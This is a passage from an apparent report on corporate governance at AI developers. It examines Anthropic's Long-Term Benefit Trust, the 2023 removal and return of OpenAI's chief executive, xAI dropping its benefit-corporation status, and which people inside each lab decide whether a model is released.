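According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement allows the company to enforce it, as well as groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company's equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not give the required percentage or period.

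Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies at AI Lab Watch, at first feared that this would let stockholders take over the Trust. The term probably has a narrower meaning. Enforcing a trust means holding the trustees to its terms, usually by suing them for a breach, and doesn't include a right to give them orders. Even so, investors have much more reason to sue trustees for ignoring the company's finances than for neglecting safety. Members of the public, whom Anthropic cited as the reason for the Trust, are not listed as enforcers.

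### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. None has a financial stake in Anthropic. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect their successors. Before each appointment, they must seek and consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive, but do not need their approval.

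The trustees depend on Anthropic for most of their information. Under a separate agreement, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

Within a year the Trust had lost the two members best known for work on AI risk. Matheny left in December 2023 over a possible conflict of interest, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust had replaced neither by the end of May 2024. It later appointed Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, and Anthropic emphasised his national security experience. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,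 a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined.

That left three trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became the fourth in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. A fifth had yet to be appointed. In a later comment, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke and did not explain why Cuéllar was missing. Kingston thought the group was well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to judge the danger that people lose control of an AI system. That gap matters for a rule on dangerous models because the trustees choose the directors, and trustees who cannot assess a technical warning themselves have to rely on someone else's opinion of whether a director took it seriously.

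### The seats, as planned and as filled

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Under the certificate, the Trust would gain the right to do so on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust gained the right to elect two of the five directors in July 2024. Because the company raised the money quickly, that number rose to three in November 2024, two and a half years before the 2027 date.

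The trustees used these rights slowly. They were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. Another director, Luke Muehlhauser, left at about the same time, so the board stayed at four people instead of growing to five as planned. By January 2026 the trustees had also appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Their next confirmed appointment was Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026. Anthropic said that with his arrival, directors appointed by the Trust "now make up a majority of the Board."

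By then the board had seven members, so a majority meant four, and Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with only three of them, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The two candidates for the fourth are Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment on February 13, 2026, without stating who had elected him. Amodei was already a director, and the Trust was eventually to fill her seat. They can't both count, because the Trust would then have had its majority before Narasimhan joined. Kingston thinks Amodei is more likely. If he is right, the majority included one of the company's own top executives, which made the oversight less independent than the 2023 announcement described.

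The Trust's appointees held a majority for about five weeks. Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, leaving six directors, and on either count the Trust had appointed three of them. Kingston found no date for a replacement.

The Trust met the four-year deadline, but only briefly, and it did not have a board majority until seventeen months after it gained the right to one. If the board had split in 2025 over releasing a dangerous model, the Trust's directors could not have won the vote on their own.

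### The power to override the trustees

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is a stockholder, and investors would face a serious risk if nobody could overrule it. Morley and colleagues describe one set of amendment rules for Anthropic's certificate, the trust agreement and the Trust's main contracts with Anthropic. Under those rules, the trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be making a deal with their own appointees.

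Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and defended it on the grounds that the Trust was an experiment. People rarely get a new institution right at the first attempt, and trustees who pick their own successors could go badly wrong with nobody able to correct them. But if stockholders could easily undo the arrangement, they would do so just when the trustees were blocking a profitable decision. The designers compromised by raising the required supermajority over time, as the company gained experience with the Trust and the stakes grew.

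*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, May 2024) argued that outsiders could not tell whether this compromise protected anything, because Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajorities. If a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach the threshold, they could strip the Trust of its powers whenever it displeased them. They might not need to vote, because trustees who knew of the threat could avoid displeasing them.

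Stein-Perlman also treated the secrecy as evidence that the terms were weak, since publishing a percentage would do Anthropic almost no harm and he could think of no other good reason to withhold it. He wanted the company to publish the agreement, but suggested that letting an outside auditor read it and report on it might be enough. He did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and accepted that somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

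One reader of the post went further, arguing that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions in a company that might pause its work for months or years unless they could prevent it. Another replied that the investors might have thought a pause unlikely. People also invest despite a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. The reply is stronger, so the size of the investments is poor evidence about who controls the company.

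### What the certificate showed

Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and published the missing figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), but warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole. To change the Class T terms, stockholders had to reach the certificate's "Transfer Approval Threshold." Both ways of reaching it became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to its third seat.

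| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **By group (all three required)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| **Or by all voting shares together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Neither route counts non-voting preferred stock, and the combined count also excludes Class T. An investor who bought only non-voting shares therefore had no say in either, however much it paid.

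Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders have 40 million votes, the Series A investors 10 million, the other preferred investors 30 million, and employees and other holders of common stock 20 million. In 2026 they vote on a proposal to end the Trust's right to elect directors. The founders cast 32 million votes in favour, the Series A investors 6 million and the other preferred investors 24 million, and all other votes are against. The proposal reaches the threshold because it has the support of 80% of the founders' votes, 60% of the Series A votes and 80% of the other preferred votes, even though only 62% of all votes support it.

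Now suppose that the founders again cast 32 million votes in favour and all the Series A investors and employees join them, but the other preferred investors cast only 21 million in favour. Total support rises to 83%, but the proposal fails because support among the other preferred investors is 70%, below the required 75%, and total support is below the 85% needed by the other route. Before November 2025, the same votes would have been enough by either route.

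The founders mattered most under these rules. By voting together they could block the group route, and if they held more than 15% of all votes they could block the combined route too. Outside investors could not then have taken away the Trust's powers against the founders' wishes. The trustees had less protection against the founders themselves, who could have taken those powers away if enough investors joined them.

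The certificate also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five with three directors from the Trust, that meant four votes, including at least two from the Trust's directors. This was a substantial safeguard only once the trustees had filled their seats. On the four-member board of mid-2024, three votes would have been enough if the rule counted sitting directors, so the other three could have outvoted Kreps. The trustees' delay in appointing directors prolonged the period in which their powers were easiest to remove. Even the directors they elected owed their duties to the company and did not have to vote as the trustees wished.

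One clause may have given the Trust further protection. Stein-Perlman read it to mean that Anthropic could not disempower the holder of the Class T shares as long as the shares existed, and that they would exist until the Trust chose to convert them. Taken literally, this would mean the override had no effect, and he suspected that he had misunderstood the clause.

The certificate disclosed the percentages that critics had said were hidden, and they were not trivially low. It did not show who held the voting shares. Stein-Perlman later tried to work this out and tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable, though public information was too limited to be sure.

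The larger gap was the trust agreement, which remained unpublished. Anthropic had described a failsafe that stockholders could use on their own, but the certificate also required the board's approval, so Stein-Perlman suspected that the description referred to the trust agreement. Delaware law requires a board resolution for any amendment to a certificate, but not for a change to a private trust agreement. Stockholders who could not alter the Class T shares might therefore still have been able to change how the trustees were chosen or what they had to do with their votes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic later revised the balance of power for its public listing, and the terms it filed in October 2026 let the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

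## OpenAI's board replaced and xAI's benefit status dropped, 2023 to 2024

The power to replace a company's leaders does little if the people who hold it cannot make the change last. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. Five days later, Altman was back in his job and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

### What the board did

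The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Brockman did not take part in the meeting where the board dismissed Altman. That left four of the six directors, a majority, to decide.

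OpenAI's other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. The 2019 structure gave the non-profit's board control of the operating business, and the 2016 bylaws allowed only directors to elect or remove directors, so investors had no vote on these decisions.

The board gave almost no notice. Brockman said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of the management team who knew beforehand. The board made her interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities.

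By the next day, the press was reporting that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. On November 19 the board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch. On November 20 Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of 800 employees signed. Murati also signed.

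Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. Bret Taylor, whom the employees had requested as a director in their letter, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. D'Angelo was the only one of the four existing directors who kept his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first.

### Why a valid decision did not last

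The directors reversed the dismissal themselves. No court overturned it, and no investor had the votes to do so. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the new board could take office only because the old one agreed. The four directors could lawfully have kept their seats and left Shear in charge, but OpenAI might have had hardly any staff left.

Hundreds of people who threaten to resign together usually find it hard to follow through, because each needs another job and may doubt that the others will leave. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed much of that difficulty. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and supplied the computing that OpenAI needed to operate. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off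 access to its servers.

Employees also had money at stake. Many held equity they had had few chances to sell, and outside investors who had planned to buy some of it were pulling out and considering valuing it at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and in February 2024 employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

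These pressures worked because the directors could replace the chief executive but not the staff, the computing power or the buyers for the shares. None of them was a legal defect in the board's decision.

### The review and the former directors' account

The new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee a review of the events. OpenAI (2023) reported that the committee interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop (2024) noted that when the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, not the lawyers' report.

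According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." WilmerHale also found that the board had acted quickly, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

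The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

Taylor and Summers had not sat on the old board, but both owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. That is a reason for some caution about their conclusion that he was the right leader. The findings in the old board's favour, including that the public statement of November 17 accurately described the old board's reasons, are more convincing because the new board had little to gain from them.

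One former director put more weight on the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, quotes the director's statement that the goal was to strengthen OpenAI and "make it more able to achieve its mission," which took priority. Fan and Nguyen also cite an unnamed source who described a cultural split between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercialisation, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the non-profit's mission. That account is harder to reconcile with the review, which ruled out the pace of development as a cause.

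The former director's account and the review can both be true. A board that relies on its chief executive for information cannot supervise the mission if it doesn't believe him, even if no particular product is in dispute. Three years later, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the precise dynamics as contested. On the evidence so far, though, the board was not overruled after blocking a dangerous model.

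After the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on mission and strategy, which preceded the Safety and Security Committee. These measures might give a future board better information, but they would not give it more leverage over staff or suppliers.

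### The amoral-drift argument

The Harvard chapter builds on a theory of "amoral drift" by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which explains how companies with social aims lose them. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to raise profits by polluting more. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and sells. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bid to succeed. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the more profitable policy before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

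The usual remedies, such as extra votes for some shares or control by a charitable foundation, take power away from shareholders. OpenAI had limited shareholders' power about as much as a company can.

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Ordinary employees and suppliers have reason to be cautious, because a failed gamble can leave employees jobless and suppliers unpaid. But start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce talent and computing, so they pay partly in equity, which gives the recipients a large share of any success. The chapter calls employees and suppliers paid this way "superstakeholders." They want profit as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing what they supply. Fear of unemployment does little to restrain skilled AI developers, because other companies are eager to hire them.

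OpenAI's crisis fits much of this argument. Employees with equity and a supplier with a large investment forced the board to back down, and the board had misjudged how they would react. The chapter suggests that the board may have been slow to sense the mood because it had no shareholders to answer to and was far removed from daily work. That is plausible, although the chapter presents its account of the board's thinking as speculation.

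The case is weaker evidence that profit was the motive. In their letter, the employees accused the board of undermining the mission and lacking the competence to oversee the company. They may have believed this, felt loyal to Altman, feared for their jobs, worried about their shares, or all of these at once. Their threat to leave for Microsoft does not prove that they cared most about money, because leaving could have destroyed the value of their OpenAI equity. However, investors were already talking of a zero valuation, so the employees may have thought they had little left to lose.

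If the dispute was not about safety or speed, it is also unclear whether the November events moved OpenAI's policy toward profit. The company's later actions would be better evidence of drift. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that OpenAI increasingly resembled a traditional technology company over the following year, and that many insiders thought it was neglecting its safety commitments. They also saw competition as a cause. A cautious non-profit has to keep its researchers and raise money while for-profit rivals offer higher pay and returns, and it may end up copying them to survive.

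Non-profit control does not always fail. Charitable foundations control many businesses in parts of Europe, especially Denmark, and studies generally find that these companies perform as well financially as comparable ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social performance. OpenAI's board was probably so vulnerable because it depended on a small, mobile workforce and a single large supplier, and an ordinary board in that position would have struggled as well.

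### What a written rule could have changed

A bylaw could have required the board to investigate, give written reasons and hear the chief executive before dismissing him. These steps would have addressed most of the review's criticisms, and a fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but the delay would also have given Altman's supporters more time to organise. The directors already had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, so a bylaw confirming it would have added nothing.

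A rule on how directors are replaced might have mattered more. The four directors could hand the board to people acceptable to Altman and the employees because nobody else had a say in who replaced them. If the certificate had required an independent body to approve new directors, the old board could still have resigned but could not have promised the seats to anyone. The employees would then have had less to gain by demanding a new board.

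Contracts could also have reduced some of the pressure. Before accepting Microsoft's money, OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise that it would keep supplying computing power no matter who ran OpenAI, and that it would not recruit OpenAI's staff during a leadership dispute. Microsoft might have refused, and OpenAI needed the money. No bylaw could have made employees stay or investors complete the share purchase.

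The Harvard chapter suggests that a developer could change people's incentives by granting performance shares, whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals over a set period, typically three years. Whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay. The chapter suggests giving that job to an outside body similar to Anthropic's Trust, because a board's commitment to safety might weaken along with the company's. Three years is also too short to account for harms that appear a decade later, but few recruits would accept waiting much longer for their pay.

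The company could also borrow the money and pay people in cash. With one kind of bond, it does not have to repay investors if it meets its social goals. With another, investors accept low interest, but their debt turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Either bond would make abandoning the mission expensive for the people pushing for it. Finding enough lenders who care about the mission would be difficult, though, and OpenAI had already found that donations could not cover its costs.

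The chapter doubts that public benefit corporation status would have prevented the outcome, and this seems right, because that status would have let the directors weigh the mission against profit, which they could already do. A rule against releasing a dangerous model would face similar pressure from staff and investors, but it would be somewhat easier to uphold because a safety body that blocks a release needs staff only to refrain from releasing the model, while a board that dismisses a chief executive needs them to work for the successor.

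### xAI gives up its benefit status

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had meanwhile set up a competitor, xAI, in Nevada. xAI lost its public-benefit commitment in a simpler way, by deleting it. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business registry, shows that xAI filed ordinary for-profit articles of incorporation (Nevada's name for the certificate) on March 9, 2023, and had not amended them by April 14. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, reports that xAI amended them later in April to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC.

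Peterson first drew attention to xAI's benefit status in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, an article for The Information. Gizmodo quoted the general purpose stated in the filing, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." This is almost word for word how the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) defines the general public benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. The stated purpose does not mention AI or safety. Nevada law would have let xAI add a specific benefit and declare that it took priority over other interests, which could have made the commitment much stronger.

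In May 2024, xAI amended its articles again and ended its benefit status. This is harder to do in Nevada than in Delaware, which has required only a majority of the voting stock since 2020. In Nevada, at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares must approve, including shares that normally carry no vote, and a company's own documents cannot lower the threshold. Holders of slightly more than a third of any one class can therefore block the change.

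A high voting threshold protects a commitment only if some of the shareholders want to keep it. Fan and Nguyen list Musk as xAI's sole director, so any board approval required only his vote. On May 26, 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion by selling a new series of preferred stock. If it issued those shares before the amendment, two-thirds of them had to vote in favour. If the amendment came first, only the earlier shareholders could vote, and they were probably a small group with close ties to Musk.

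As a benefit corporation, xAI had to send its shareholders an annual report and post it on its website. The report had to measure the company's social and environmental performance against an independent standard. The directors also had to state whether the company had failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit. The Future of Life Institute describes the duty to report but lists no report from xAI. The company held the status for about thirteen months. Reports are normally due within 120 days of the end of the financial year, so if xAI used the calendar year, its first was due at the end of April 2024, shortly before it dropped the status.

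Nevada allows lawsuits over a failure to publish a report, among other grounds. The company, any director, or a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares can sue. Because Musk was the only director, that left the larger shareholders. A company can also give others the right to sue through its articles or bylaws, so a developer could let an outside safety organisation sue without owning shares. The court cannot, however, order the company to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit.

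The change stayed out of the news for more than a year. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and again in May 2025. That same month, Fortune (2025) still counted xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal commentary on xAI's "benefit corporation strategy," also treated the status as current when OpenAI's plans to convert were already in the news.

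For the change, the Future of Life Institute cites an article that LASST, a legal advocacy group, published on August 25, 2025, about fifteen months after the amendment. Nevada's benefit corporation law requires a supermajority vote to end the status but does not require a public announcement. To give outsiders time to object, a company could add a rule to its articles requiring it to publish the proposed change a set period before shareholders vote on it.

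## Safety policies and who decides on a release, 2023 to 2026

xAI needed a vote of its shareholders to drop its benefit status. A developer can usually rewrite its safety framework without asking them, even though the framework is often the only document in which the company sets out what it will do with a dangerous model. Certificates, bylaws and trusts mostly settle who sits on the board. A framework settles which tests a model must pass before release and who approves the result.

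### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as based on if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do certain dangerous things.

Staff first test the model against capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. If the model has reached a threshold, staff assess whether its safeguards are strong enough. These include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Staff write up their findings, and senior executives decide whether to release the model.

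How a safety policy treats inconclusive tests matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it had not. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports taking the same precaution in some cases.

Test results were often inconclusive, and Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A rule against releasing dangerous models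 therefore gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which models are dangerous.

A framework is normally only an internal policy, so a member of the public cannot sue just because the company broke it, and the company can change it when a requirement becomes inconvenient or turns out to be a mistake. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason led to a change. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality testing.

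In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It first activated that standard the same month. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was lowering a standard that it had to meet itself.

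### The path of a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group with the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, to help its leaders and board make safety decisions. Under the April 2025 version, the group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker.

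The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The framework does not require the committee's consent for a release, although the committee has had the power to halt one since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI can therefore release a model unless the committee learns of a problem and halts the release in time. If the framework required consent, any delay in informing the committee would also delay the release.

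OpenAI's executives also control most of the process for changing the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the executive leadership are among those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight," which is weaker than approval.

Until April 2025, OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the version adopted that month, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's limit on its own releases then depended partly on what its least careful competitor released.

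A company can weaken a framework without changing the text. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed its head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The other groups may do the work just as well, but a rule that relies on a particular team's findings needs to specify what happens if the company closes that team.

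### The path of a decision at Anthropic

Under its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. The company's specialists draft each report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

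Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board to approve the release. The policy also does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer's signature is a weaker check than it seems.

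One exception gives the Trust more power than its own published terms do. Anthropic may argue that its model adds little risk because other developers' models already impose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees can then refuse, at least on paper, without having to replace any directors.

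This veto is fragile. It applies only if someone at Anthropic decides that the argument plays a "major role," and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. The board can also remove the veto by amending the policy, which requires it to consult the trustees but not to get their agreement. Anthropic could have made the veto much stronger by writing it into the certificate of incorporation as a right of the Class T shares.

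The trustees gained some smaller powers in April 2026. They can require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they cannot stop a release. They normally publish their comments, although a review requested by the trustees may be private. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

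Anthropic's investor documents did not settle the question either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could still make the decision under its general authority over the company, but only if it knew about the release and chose to intervene.

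### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the decision to internal councils. In the February 2025 version, councils such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council had to approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. Google's management controls these councils, and no trust or charity helps choose their members.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, gave the decision to a leadership team. After researchers and product staff had reviewed the remaining risk, the team could approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so its leaders ultimately answer to him. Both companies' frameworks, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, leave the ordinary release decision to people inside the company.

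### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, in force until February 2026, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the missing safeguard was security against theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

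A footnote allowed an exception to the commitment. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the danger. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object but could not block it. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the Trust did not form a majority of the board until April, so the trustees also could not count on having enough board votes to reject the change.

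The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

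Neither promise covers the case that worries many people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic no longer has to pause in that case, though it may still choose to, and it added a sentence in April 2026 to make this clear. Version 2.2 also required executives to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to go ahead "before moving forward." The new version requires only that they be told promptly after executives approve the Risk Report.

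Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards that future models would need were probably impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic chose not to define its future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

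Anthropic's larger argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but a weaker one for changing the policy in February 2026, because Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and the footnote in version 2.2 already allowed for it. The main change is that the company no longer has a commitment in most cases, whereas before it needed a specific reason to depart from one.

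*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the additional reporting but noted that it still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to report. The assessment also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it judged honesty about constraints better than promises a company would not keep. That seems right if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. But if the promise might have held, giving it up early made a pause less likely, since a company under pressure is most likely to pause when it has already said that it must.

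Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July 2026. Some of these changes, such as the trustees' new role in outside reviews, strengthened the policy. These changes were as easy to adopt as version 3.0 and would be as easy to reverse.

### The directors' duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems in their company, so they cannot avoid responsibility for a dangerous release simply by leaving the decision to the chief executive. The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company that paid roughly $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for informing them of such problems.

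Stockholders rarely win these claims. They must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a reporting system or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Bad luck, poor judgement and ordinary negligence are not enough. But a director who did either of these things has acted in bad faith and breached the duty of loyalty, so a clause in the certificate that shields directors from damages for carelessness does not protect that director.

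For many years the duty seemed almost impossible to enforce. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made it more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made and laid off a third of its staff. A stockholder who obtained the board's records found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report problems to the directors. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

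The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Chief Justice Strine rejected this defence, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream and that the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. The court let the lawsuit proceed but did not decide whether the directors were liable. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

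If a court treated catastrophic risk as mission critical for an AI developer, the board would need something like the system that Blue Bell lacked:

- a committee, or the full board, with express responsibility for the safety of models
- a regular schedule for reviewing test results, incidents and departures from the framework
- a procedure that requires staff to bring serious warnings to directors, even if the chief executive disagrees with them
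- minutes that show what the directors heard and what they did about it

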